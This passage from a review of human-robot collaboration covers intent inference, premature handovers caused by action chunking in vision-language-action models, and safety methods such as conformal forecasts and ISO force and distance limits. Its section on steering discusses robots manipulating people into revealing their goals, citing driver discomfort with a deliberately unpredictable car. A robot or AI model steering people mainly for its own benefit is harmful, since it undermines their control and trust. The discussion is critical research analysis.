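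The method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the session but kept making some wrong guesses until about halfway through. It also did better than the alternatives in two demonstrations on a real robot, with one extra step for a kale and tomato smoothie and three for a parfait. However, one of the researchers acted as the partner. The method also assumes that people act rationally, keep the same goal and never wait for the robot to act first, though a real cook might stand back and let the robot continue.

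### When the other side is trying to hide

The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider followed one of several routes, and the seeker had a list of the routes but no information about which one the hider was following. The seeker could see the hider only some of the time, so it lacked a full record of the hider's past movements. Because the area was small, the software calculated in advance where the routes diverged.

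The seeker first shows itself, which makes the hider flee towards one of these places. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider turns as it returns to its planned route. Chasing the hider directly gives the seeker less information, because the hider keeps making the same evasive move whatever its route.

In all four environments, the seeker caught a simulated hider faster with this method than by exploring at random or chasing it. With real robots, the method took an average of 27 time steps, while random exploration took 39 more and chasing 24 more. A researcher steered the hider along routes from the seeker's list, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against someone who invents a new route or realises what the seeker is doing.

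### Whether people mind being steered

A cook may be happy for the robot to fetch a bowl they need anyway, but less happy to find that it has taken over all the gathering to get them to reveal what they are making. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer rather than the person's own considered interests. By this definition, fetching the bowl seems acceptable if the robot uses what it learns to help. Frightening the hider into giving away its route clearly serves the seeker, though that is part of the game.

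Ghose and colleagues reply that the robot balances learning about the goal against making progress on the task, so its actions should be useful even if its guess is wrong. The low number of extra steps supports this. But the cooks were simulated, and the study has no ratings from people who experienced the steering, so it doesn't show whether people would mind losing control over the order of their work.

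The closest evidence comes from a driving study, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 people drove in a simulator alongside a car that repeatedly merged into their lane. One version of the car behaved predictably and gave way, while another was deliberately unpredictable to make the drivers yield. On a seven-point scale, drivers gave the predictable car a median rating of 5 for both comfort and trust, and the unpredictable car 2 for both. A version that switched between the two behaviors scored 4 for comfort and 3 for trust.

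Mun and colleagues' car was designed to influence the driver, not to find out where the driver wanted to go, and much of the discomfort may have come from its unpredictability. A robot that quietly fetches shared ingredients might not bother anyone. Still, the results suggest people can dislike being influenced even when the robot performs its task well.

Ghose and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A person could name a broad goal, such as oatmeal, and the robot could learn the details from what they do next. This would take fewer questions than asking about every topping, and the robot would have less reason to steer someone who had already said what they were making.

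## Robots that help too early: a study of collaborative assembly

A robot can correctly infer what its partner needs next and still offer it too soon. Someone tightening a bolt may need another one next, but a robot arm that reaches across the table before they finish gets in the way. Xu and colleagues found this problem while training robots to help with assembly. They traced it to how vision-language-action models (VLAs) predict movements, then developed a remedy and tested it with 16 participants.

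The researchers trained the robot on three tasks, using 100 demonstrations for each. In one, the person picks a block and the robot fetches and places a matching one. The other two are assembling the miniature chair and assembling a radio, which is the longest and most complex of the three. In all three, the person never says what they need.

The main VLA was π0.5, the same model that RoboMME used to compare types of memory. It finished the chair in every run, while a network without π0.5's pretraining finished it only half the time. Handovers were the hardest skill to learn. With 20 demonstrations of the radio task, π0.5 made no errors in handling the parts, but it needed up to 60 to hand them over reliably.

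### One image, 1.6 seconds of movement

The robot used its scene and wrist cameras, with no video or gaze data from glasses. Xu and colleagues assume that the current observation is enough to identify the person's intent. This seems reasonable in these tasks, since the half-built chair shows which part comes next and a held-out hand shows that the person is ready for it.

But the assumption covers only the present. An image of someone tightening a bolt shows that the robot should wait now, but not what it should do a second later, when the person may or may not have finished. π0.5 predicts 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds of movement, from that one image.

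Moving early often helps. In the chair task, the robot could fetch the next tool while the person was still working and then wait with it. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) describes a robot that starts moving before the user has finished speaking. A learned gate detects when the robot has heard enough to begin, which cut the average time per task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. Both robots move early because they already have enough evidence for the movement, whereas a robot that hands over a bolt too soon has no evidence yet that the person is ready.

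### How a robot learns to move while it should wait

*Action leakage* occurs when an action chunk includes movements that belong to the person's next intent. It comes from the training data. In this invented demonstration, a person tightens a bolt for five seconds while a human operator steers the robot's arm, which holds the next bolt. At 5.0 seconds the person holds out a hand, and we assume for simplicity that the operator starts the handover at once.

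| Time | What the cameras show | The 16 movements the network learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Person tightening the bolt | 16 steps of waiting |
| 4.0 s | Person tightening the bolt | 10 steps of waiting, 6 of handover |
| 4.7 s | Person tightening the bolt | 3 steps of waiting, 13 of handover |
| 5.0 s | Hand held out | 16 steps of handover |

The operator timed every movement correctly, but a problem arises when software cuts the recording into chunks and pairs each one with the observation at its start. From the chunk starting at 4.7 seconds, the network learns that an image of someone still at work is followed almost immediately by a handover. Because the images at 2.0, 4.0 and 4.7 seconds look much alike, the network can't reliably match each one to its chunk. When it later has to wait for a real person, it sometimes produces a chunk that includes a handover.

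If *z* is the person's intent, a 16-step chunk that starts at step *t* leaks when

z₍ₜ₊ₖ₎ ≠ zₜ for some k from 1 to 15

This is a version of the fixed-intent assumption. The VLA's policy assumes a single intent *z* for the whole chunk, but the training chunk contains movements made under two. The network has no record of the change, so it learns the handover as part of the behavior for when the person is working. The persistence filter also allowed intent to change, but it needed new observations before it switched, whereas a leaking chunk switches without any.

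Chunking was originally meant to fix the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues describe how earlier robots that predicted one movement at a time could freeze during a pause, because each image looked like the one before and the usual response was to stay still. With chunks, a network can learn to pause for a certain number of steps and then move. This works well when a robot is alone and the length of the pause doesn't matter much, but with a partner, the pause should end when the person is ready, and the network can't predict when that will be.

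### What shorter horizons and longer waits achieve

One obvious response is to shorten the execution horizon, so that the robot discards most of each chunk and looks again. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose every moment of the five-second wait looks the same to the network, so that it picks at random among the 50 chunks that start during the wait. A robot that carries out *E* steps of each chunk then spends this share of its waiting time on leaked movement:

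(E − 1) / (2W)

Here *W* is the length of the wait in steps. The share is 15% if the robot carries out all 16 steps, 11% if it carries out 12 and 3% if it carries out four. The longest possible false start also falls from 1.5 seconds to 0.3, which gives the robot more chances to detect that nobody has held out a hand.

The formula gives zero for a single step, but a real robot can still start too early. The start of a reach can look like a pause in the work, and small errors can push the arm away from where it learned to wait. Xu and colleagues point out that a chunk can cross the boundary at any step, so a shorter horizon reduces false starts but doesn't rule them out.

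According to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), replanning more often can make a robot more responsive, but it also requires more computation and more transitions between chunks that the network generated independently. *SEAM* (2026) explains why those transitions can be rough. The network starts each chunk from new random numbers, and there may be several valid ways to do a task, so one chunk may begin a grasp from above and the next may approach from the side even though the scene has hardly changed. A robot that carries out 4 steps of each 16-step chunk and replaces the other 12 has many opportunities to change plans in this way. Xu and colleagues measured the jerkiness of ten handovers at each horizon and found that longer horizons gave noticeably smoother motion.

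Other researchers adjust the horizon as the robot works. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates it for each chunk from the network's internal attention weights. The horizon lengthens while the arm moves through a stable scene and shortens when the arm grasps or places something. Xu and colleagues object that such methods don't identify where in the chunk the waiting ends. Such a method might even treat a quiet wait as a stable scene and set a long horizon when a short one would be safer.

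*Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead describes a method that generates several chunks in parallel and carries out fewer steps when the model is uncertain. That could help near a handover, where some chunks would have the robot wait and others would have it move. It would do little if most of the chunks contained the same mistake. Neither method seems to have been tested with a person who isn't ready.

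The other response is to record more waiting. In the calculation above, doubling the wait to ten seconds halves the share of leaked movement at every horizon. But each wait still ends with a handover, so the last 15 observations before it are still paired with chunks that contain leaked movement. Xu and colleagues conclude that more waiting data makes false starts less likely but doesn't solve the problem.

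Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks more encouraging in *HABIT*, a dataset of robots working near people. In an early version of their recordings, the person pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot started to move before it had seen any gesture. The researchers then varied the wait before pointing, up to 30 seconds. After this change, the robot waited steadily for the gesture, even when it came four minutes late.

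The two findings can be reconciled. The early recordings contained almost no waiting, so the robot could learn to treat the instruction alone as the signal to start. Varying the wait corrected that, but leakage at the end of a wait is a separate problem. Song and colleagues' robots also carried out only four steps of each chunk. With the waits used for one task, about 7% of waiting observations would have movement somewhere in a ten-step chunk, but only about 2% would have it in the first four steps. The short horizon may therefore have contributed as much to their success as the extra waiting did.

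Starting before the person had finished was also the most common coordination failure in Song and colleagues' tasks that required close cooperation, such as dusting a shelf after the person had lifted the objects off it. The researchers filmed these tasks from the person's head as well, but trained the robots only on footage from the robot's three cameras. So neither study shows whether first-person video would help a robot tell sooner that someone is about to finish.

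### Steering the robot toward waiting

Xu and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and intervene when it generates a chunk. Their software groups the arm positions in the demonstrations to find the places where the robot usually waited, and draws a zone around each. Favouring slow movements would have been the simplest approach, but they found that it interfered with delicate work, which is also slow. While the arm is inside one of the zones, the software does three things.

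1. It generates 16 candidate chunks instead of one.
2. It favours candidates that end near the waiting position and don't drift away from it, then picks the best.
3. It shifts the movements in the chosen chunk back towards the waiting position.

For the second step, each chunk *a* gets a reward *r(a)* between 0 and 1. The software samples from an adjusted version of the network's distribution π:

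π′(a | c) ∝ π(a | c) exp(2 r(a))

where *c* is what the robot currently observes. A chunk with the maximum reward gets about 7.4 times as much weight as an equally likely one with none. The network builds a chunk gradually out of random numbers, so the software can apply this preference along the way by copying promising candidates and dropping others. At the end, the robot uses the candidate with the highest reward.

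Sampling 16 candidates is effective because only one needs to be good. If each had an independent 60% chance of leaking, all 16 would leak only about 0.03% of the time. The candidates are not independent, because the software copies some of them, but sampling several still helps for the same reason.

The third step is needed because even a waiting arm wanders. The software replaces each planned position *x* with

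x′ = (1 − w) x + w B

where *B* is the waiting position and *w* sets the strength of the pull. Xu and colleagues' settings make the pull quite strong near the middle of the zone. If the arm's current position scores 0.9 and the best candidate scores 0.5, *w* is about 0.87, and a movement that would have ended two centimetres from the waiting position ends less than three millimetres from it. The pull weakens towards the edge.

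The robot must also be able to leave when the person is ready. If all 16 candidates end outside the zone, every reward is zero, the pull stops, and the network behaves normally. But a single candidate that ends inside the zone can hold the robot back. Suppose the person has held out a hand and each candidate now has a 95% chance of moving towards it. If the candidates were independent, all 16 would do so in only 44% of attempts. In the other 56%, the robot would wait and plan again.

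### Five minutes with a motionless partner

Xu and colleagues measured the fault by starting the robot just before a handover, for instance holding a screwdriver, while a person sat still with their hands on the table for five minutes. They counted premature handovers, in which the robot completed the movement of giving the object away. They also measured drift, the total distance the gripper travelled while it should have been waiting. A gripper that moves back and forth by a centimetre accumulates drift without getting any closer to the person. The table shows averages over eight runs. "Steered" means that the robot used both the 16 candidates and the pull.

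| Execution horizon | Premature handovers, unsteered | Premature handovers, steered | Drift, unsteered | Drift, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 8 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 steps | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 steps | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

Steering clearly reduced premature handovers at 16 steps, where the averages correspond to about 22 in 40 minutes without it and none with it. At 12 steps, the averages correspond to about two without steering and one with it, which is no evidence of a difference, although steering did reduce drift by almost 90%.

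The number of premature handovers rises much more abruptly than the share of leaked movement in the simple calculation, possibly because a short false start does little harm on its own. Xu and colleagues describe false starts carrying the arm into positions that the network didn't see in training, from which it may complete the handover. A long horizon might carry the arm that far in a single false start. Drift can have the same effect more slowly, which is how they explain the occasional premature handover at four steps. Steering no longer applies once the arm leaves the waiting zone.

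Neither part of the method was enough alone. At 16 steps, the robot made 0.4 premature handovers per run with the candidates only and 1.5 with the pull only. The pull alone also increased average drift to more than three metres at 12 and 16 steps, though the runs varied widely.

A second comparison, on the radio task, shows a much larger effect of steering at the 12-step horizon. In five minutes, the unsteered robot made an average of 7 premature handovers and drifted 0.99 metres. With steering, it made none and drifted 0.06 metres. But each figure comes from only two runs, and the two unsteered runs must have differed a lot, with perhaps three or four premature handovers in one and ten or eleven in the other.

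It is unclear why the same horizon gave 7 premature handovers here and 0.2 in the larger test. The rate may depend heavily on the task and on where the arm is waiting. Together, the two results support the claim that steering reduces false starts, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many a 12-step robot would make. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary runs with the chair, where the robot carried out eight steps at a time, it made at most 0.1 false starts per run.

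Waiting is easier for the robot when the person sits still. The researchers noticed more false starts when the person moved, as they would during real work, but the five-minute tests don't measure this.

Steering made the robot slower to respond once the person was ready. Over 50 handovers with a 12-step horizon, the mean reaction time rose from 0.285 to 0.403 seconds. Generating 16 candidates takes only about 0.02 seconds longer than generating one, so most of the added delay probably comes from the preference for waiting. The increase of about 0.12 seconds is short compared with a handover, and no participant in the later study complained about it.

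### Faster assembly and more bumped hands

In the user study, each of the 16 participants assembled the radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four steps of each chunk without steering, and the other carried out 12 steps with steering. Both had seemed to prevent false starts in earlier tests, so the study was partly meant to find out which one people preferred to work with. Neither version made a premature handover during the study.

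The steered 12-step robot finished significantly faster and had fewer failures that required someone to reset it. It also made more mistakes it could correct by itself, such as missing a grasp and trying again. The four-step robot took longer to commit to helping. Eleven participants preferred the 12-step version, calling it smoother and faster. The five who preferred the four-step version thought it was more accurate. The questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork showed no significant differences. Both versions scored below the midpoint of published usability ratings, perhaps because the robot still failed about once per assembly.

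The 12-step robot bumped participants' hands more often, eight times compared with once (an average of 0.5 times per participant compared with 0.06). The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers didn't correct for testing many outcomes. They counted any touch on an outstretched hand as a collision, and most were light. Nobody was injured, and nobody mentioned the collisions as a source of discomfort in the interviews.

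Preventing false starts, in which the robot moves towards someone who isn't ready, didn't prevent collisions, because the collisions happened during handovers that the participants wanted. The robot inferred the participants' intent correctly and moved at roughly the right time, but its gripper went too far or to the wrong place.

Xu and colleagues attribute the collisions to the 12-step horizon, which makes the robot slower to react. The underlying problem, described in *DREAM-Chunk* (2026), is that later movements in a chunk rely on increasingly outdated information. At ten steps per second, a robot with a 12-step horizon moves for 1.2 seconds between looks, and one with a four-step horizon moves for 0.4 seconds. If someone shifts their hand just after the robot has looked, a longer horizon gives the gripper more time to reach the old position before the robot looks again.

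Steering is the other possible cause, because it changes the arm's path. The best evidence against this is that seven of the eight collisions happened outside every waiting zone, where the pull is switched off. Steering could still have contributed by delaying the start of a handover, giving the person's hand more time to move. The study can't rule this out because the two versions differed in both horizon and steering. Xu and colleagues left out an unsteered 12-step robot, which they expected to make premature handovers, and a steered four-step robot, which they considered redundant. Testing the steered four-step robot would have shown whether steering affects collisions when the robot looks often.

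Hand position also mattered. Most collisions occurred when participants held their hand near the edge of the cameras' view and higher than people had in the training demonstrations. Clearer guidance for participants or more varied demonstrations might have prevented many of these collisions. The effect of hand position is consistent with the explanation based on reactivity, since a robot that aims badly at an unfamiliar position needs to correct itself more on the way.

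The results also suggest that a robot need not use the same horizon for the whole task. It could use steering and a long horizon while it waits and fetches, then shorten the horizon to look more often as its gripper approaches a person's hand. *VLA Knows Its Limits* shortens the horizon when a robot is about to touch a cube, but nobody appears to have tried combining steering with a changing horizon in work with a person.

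## Protecting the person when the inference is wrong

A robot can infer its partner's intent correctly and still hit their hand, as the assembly robot sometimes did, or misread the intent completely without touching them. These mistakes need different protections, so it makes sense to sort them by how they affect the person.

### Four kinds of harm

The most direct harm is a collision, which happens when the person moves somewhere the robot didn't expect. Xu and colleagues counted nine, mostly light, in their user study. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) measured how often a robot arm came too close. The arm picked up an object and placed it on an operator's left hand while the operator made quick upward movements with the right. Software tried to keep the arm a minimum distance from the right hand while changing the arm's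 planned motion as little as possible.

A version that used only the hand's current position breached the limit by more than a centimetre an average of 94.3 times per run. A second version, which also forecast the hand's movement over the next second, did so 34.3 times. A third, which also widened the margin whenever the forecast was uncertain, did so twice. A run lasted about six seconds, so these are probably counts of moments in the control loop, not separate approaches. Each version had only three runs, all with one operator who followed instructions on how to move. The first version moved the arm more than twice as fast as the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

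Handovers at the wrong moment also have measured evidence, mainly from the assembly study's five-minute tests with a motionless partner.

There is more evidence on robots choosing the wrong object or step. EDITH failed in about half its trials, and HEIR's live system failed on 22 of 27 requests, although both totals include clumsy movements as well as misread intent. Picking the wrong muffin may waste only ten seconds, but a hot pan that the person believes is cold can burn them.

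Mistakes can also change how much a person relies on the robot. In Mun and colleagues' study, drivers trusted the unpredictable car less, and in Huang and colleagues' study, participants felt less safe with the robots that sometimes avoided them and sometimes approached. Neither study tested for too much trust, which could lead someone to leave a hand in a robot arm's path because the arm has always stopped before. All these figures come from laboratories and simulators, so they can't show how often misread intent injures people in ordinary use.

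### When the person stops fitting the model

A robot can help prevent collisions by becoming more cautious when its predictions start to fail. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this with β, the parameter in inverse planning that sets how reliably a person picks the best action for their goal. Robots usually treat β as fixed, but here the robot estimates it from the person's movements. Fisac and colleagues interpreted β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill, so the robot lowers its estimate of β and becomes more cautious.

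The estimate is another Bayesian filter:

b′(β) ∝ P(u | x, g, β) b(β)

Here *u* is the person's latest movement, *x* their position and *g* the goal the robot assumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person can step towards the goal or sideways. At β = 2 they step towards it 88% of the time, and at β = 0 both steps are equally likely. The robot starts 90% confident that β is 2, and then the person keeps stepping sideways.

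| Sideways steps so far | Probability that β is 2 | Forecast chance that the next step is towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

After three steps, the robot's forecast is close to an even split. Over several steps, such a forecast spreads across much of the room. The robot rejects any path point where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, so it must now leave the person more space. Its confidence can recover because the software evens out the belief slightly between observations, giving older behaviour less weight.

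Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter flying through the same room. They compared the adaptive method with two versions that kept β fixed at a low or a high value. When the robot's model was complete, all three did about equally well. When the robot didn't know about the coffee spill, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. In a third setting, people walked to two goals the robot knew and then to one it didn't. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

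The method therefore improved safety in one of three settings. The recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter. The robot's risk estimate is also optimistic, because it uses only the most dangerous moment on a path instead of adding up the risk along the whole path. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from predicting where a person will walk to inferring what they want the robot to do. In its example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table, so the right explanation is missing. The robot infers the explanation together with β, which measures how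 well that explanation accounts for the push. If β is low for every explanation, the robot can conclude that the right one is probably missing.

A robot may not notice that its inference is wrong if the wrong explanation fits the person's behaviour fairly well, because it then mistakes the remaining mismatch for noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the robot can choose from a richer set of explanations. That could be a problem for robots that get their candidate goals from a language model, since the model can propose a plausible goal for almost any behaviour.

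Confidence-aware prediction also can't respond until the person does something surprising. In the example, the person took two sideways steps before the robot calculated that its model was more likely wrong than right. If a hand is already near the gripper, the robot may not have that much time.

### Bounding the error of a forecast

Another approach is to work out in advance how wrong a forecast could be. Many networks estimate their own uncertainty, but these estimates can fail in the rare cases that safety depends on. Busellato and colleagues' network predicted ranges for the hand's future position. The ranges meant to contain it 90% of the time were accurate, but those meant to contain it 99% of the time did so only 97.6% of the time, so misses were more than twice as common as they should have been.

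*Conformal prediction* corrects for this using the network's errors on known examples. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasts from camera images. The method has four steps.

1. A network learns to use two seconds of a person's movement to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, along with an uncertainty for each.
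2. The researchers run the network on recordings it didn't learn from. They divide each actual error by the uncertainty the network predicted, which gives a score.
3. They sort the scores and pick a threshold α that almost all of them stay below.
4. While the robot works, the software draws a sphere around each predicted joint, with a radius of α times the predicted uncertainty.

With *n* recorded examples and an acceptable miss rate ε, the threshold is the score at position (1 − ε)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 999 examples and a miss rate of 1%, this is the 990th smallest score. If this score is 3.2 and the network predicts an uncertainty of 2 cm for the wrist, the sphere has a radius of 6.4 cm.

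The method works because a new score is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones, so it has a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest. This holds however poor the network is, because a worse network gets larger spheres. But the new movement has to resemble the recorded ones, or the positions are no longer equally likely. Guaranteeing a very low miss rate also requires a lot of data. Thumm and colleagues aimed for 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 examples.

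A program uses the spheres to check every movement before the robot makes it. At each control step, the program adds an emergency stop to the end of the next planned movement. It then checks whether the space the arm would sweep through before stopping overlaps the space the person might reach in that time. If it does, the robot continues with the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

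The usual alternative comes from the international safety standard ISO 13855 and assumes that any part of the body could move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The table compares the results on a public set of recorded human movements. A miss means a joint was outside its predicted region.

| How the software predicts the person's reach | Median volume | Miss rate | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
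|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed from ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, a threshold for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncorrected | 0.011 m³ | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The separate thresholds give regions 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case assumption does, so the robot has to stop less often for someone who is nearby but out of its way. However, the miss rate is about 30 times higher. Without the correction (last row), the bound allows one dangerous failure every 62 hours.

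### What one failure in a million hours means

A missed forecast is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person. Thumm and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers:

failures per hour = checks per hour × P(miss) × P(contact | miss)

The program checks the robot's movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The probability that a forecast misses at least one joint is about 0.013. To estimate how often a missed forecast leads to a contact that the program had judged impossible, the researchers placed more than 400 missed forecasts at random positions around a simulated robot, 265 billion times in total. Four placements led to such a contact. Multiplying the number of checks per hour by these two probabilities gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The published bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is higher because four contacts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the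 researchers wanted a bound that held with 99.999% confidence.

This amounts to at most one dangerous failure in about 1.05 million hours, or 120 years of continuous operation. The rate is just below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for *performance level d*, the reliability rating that designers commonly aim for in applications with people and robots.

The bound depends heavily on the simulated situation, in which the person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone who assembles furniture with a robot could be within its reach the whole time. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound rises 26-fold to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, far above the limit. The researchers also set the thresholds using only one person's movements and tested them on another's, and the miss rate was 0.016% instead of the intended 0.01%. They removed any movement faster than 2 metres per second,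 so the test leaves out the sudden lunges that might matter most.

Thumm and colleagues call the bound necessary but not sufficient for certification. The relevant standard, ISO 13849-1, also requires protection against hardware and software faults. Their system has a single processing channel, with no backup if that channel fails, and it assumes that exactly one person is present. A forecast typically takes 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between camera frames, and the researchers leave timing guarantees to future work. In every test with a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't say how many tests they ran.

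A monitor also checks for poses unlike those in the training data and replaces them with earlier predictions. This keeps the robot running, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover these substituted predictions. In the simulation, the monitor removed only two of the missed forecasts.

Neither Thumm and colleagues nor Busellato and colleagues used smart glasses. Busellato and colleagues put their hand tracker on the table because head-mounted cameras have a narrow view and the wearer's own body can block it. Separate sensors also keep working if the glasses a robot uses to infer intent slip or lose their connection. The robot may then fetch the wrong thing, but it can still detect a hand in its way.

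### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

The oldest protections work without predicting what the person wants. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1:2025) is the main international standard for industrial robots. For work close to people, it includes *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops to keep its distance, and *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or hit.

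A simple calculation gives the distance the robot needs. Suppose a person walks straight towards it at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards them at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and covers 0.075 metres while braking. The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds, so the distance is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.075 ≈ 0.77 m

Sensor errors would increase this distance. At the approach speed of 2 metres per second given in ISO 13855, it would be about 0.93 metres. The distance is the same whether the person is reaching for a screwdriver or their phone, or has tripped, so a robot that has misread their intent still stops in time.

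A handover can't keep that distance, because the gripper has to reach the person's hand. Slowing the robot to 0.1 metres per second, with equally strong brakes, would reduce the distance it needs to 27 cm. However slowly it moved, it would still need at least 16 cm, because the person moves that far before the robot reacts. The robot could stop further away and let the person take the tool from a motionless gripper. If it is to bring the tool all the way to an outstretched hand, as the assembly robot did, the system has to allow contact and protect the person by limiting the contact force.

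Halving a moving arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy (½mv²) to a quarter. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg carries 0.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 0.125 joules at half that speed. The program that Thumm and colleagues used can allow contact as long as the arm's energy stays below the level that causes pain or injury, but they tested it only in the stricter mode that forbids contact.

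How much force is safe also depends on the tool. A push that is harmless with a sponge can injure someone with the tip of a screwdriver, which concentrates the force on a small area. Consistent with this, the 2025 edition of the ISO standard avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be verified as collaborative. A force limit does not require knowing what the person wants, but somebody has to consider everything the robot might be holding, which is easier for an assembly station with four tools than for a kitchen.

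### Which standard covers a robot at home

The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), doesn't apply in a kitchen. It covers installing robots and putting them to use in workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. It explicitly excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access.

Household robots fall under ISO 13482. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers "mobile servant robots" and allows for physical contact with people. It states that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published. Manufacturers of household robots therefore had no agreed force limit to design for.

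ISO's catalogue lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as current but due for replacement. It lists the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition also covers service robots in commercial use. Intertek, a certification company, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition may be out or close to publication.

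Safety standards change slowly. The latest revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, took almost eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

### Gentle mistakes

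Distance and force limits prevent a robot from hitting someone hard, but a robot can stay within them and still do something the person doesn't want, such as throwing away the onions a cook has just chopped. It could also injure someone without any impact, for instance by gently handing them a hot pan when they asked for the cold one next to it. Most of the studies in Sárosi's review concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls or hardware failures.

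Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that when a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decisions. Stopping doesn't correct that mistake and can make things worse. Suppose a robot is pouring boiling water into the wrong bowl and the cook reaches out to stop it. A program that only tracks distance would freeze the arm in the pouring position. To tip the kettle back, the robot would first need to infer why the cook is reaching.

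Clarifying questions help with such mistakes if the robot detects that it is unsure. Bobu and colleagues' measure could help here, because low confidence in every explanation is a good reason to ask or wait. The robot could also put the kettle down next to the bowl before pouring, to give the cook a chance to object.
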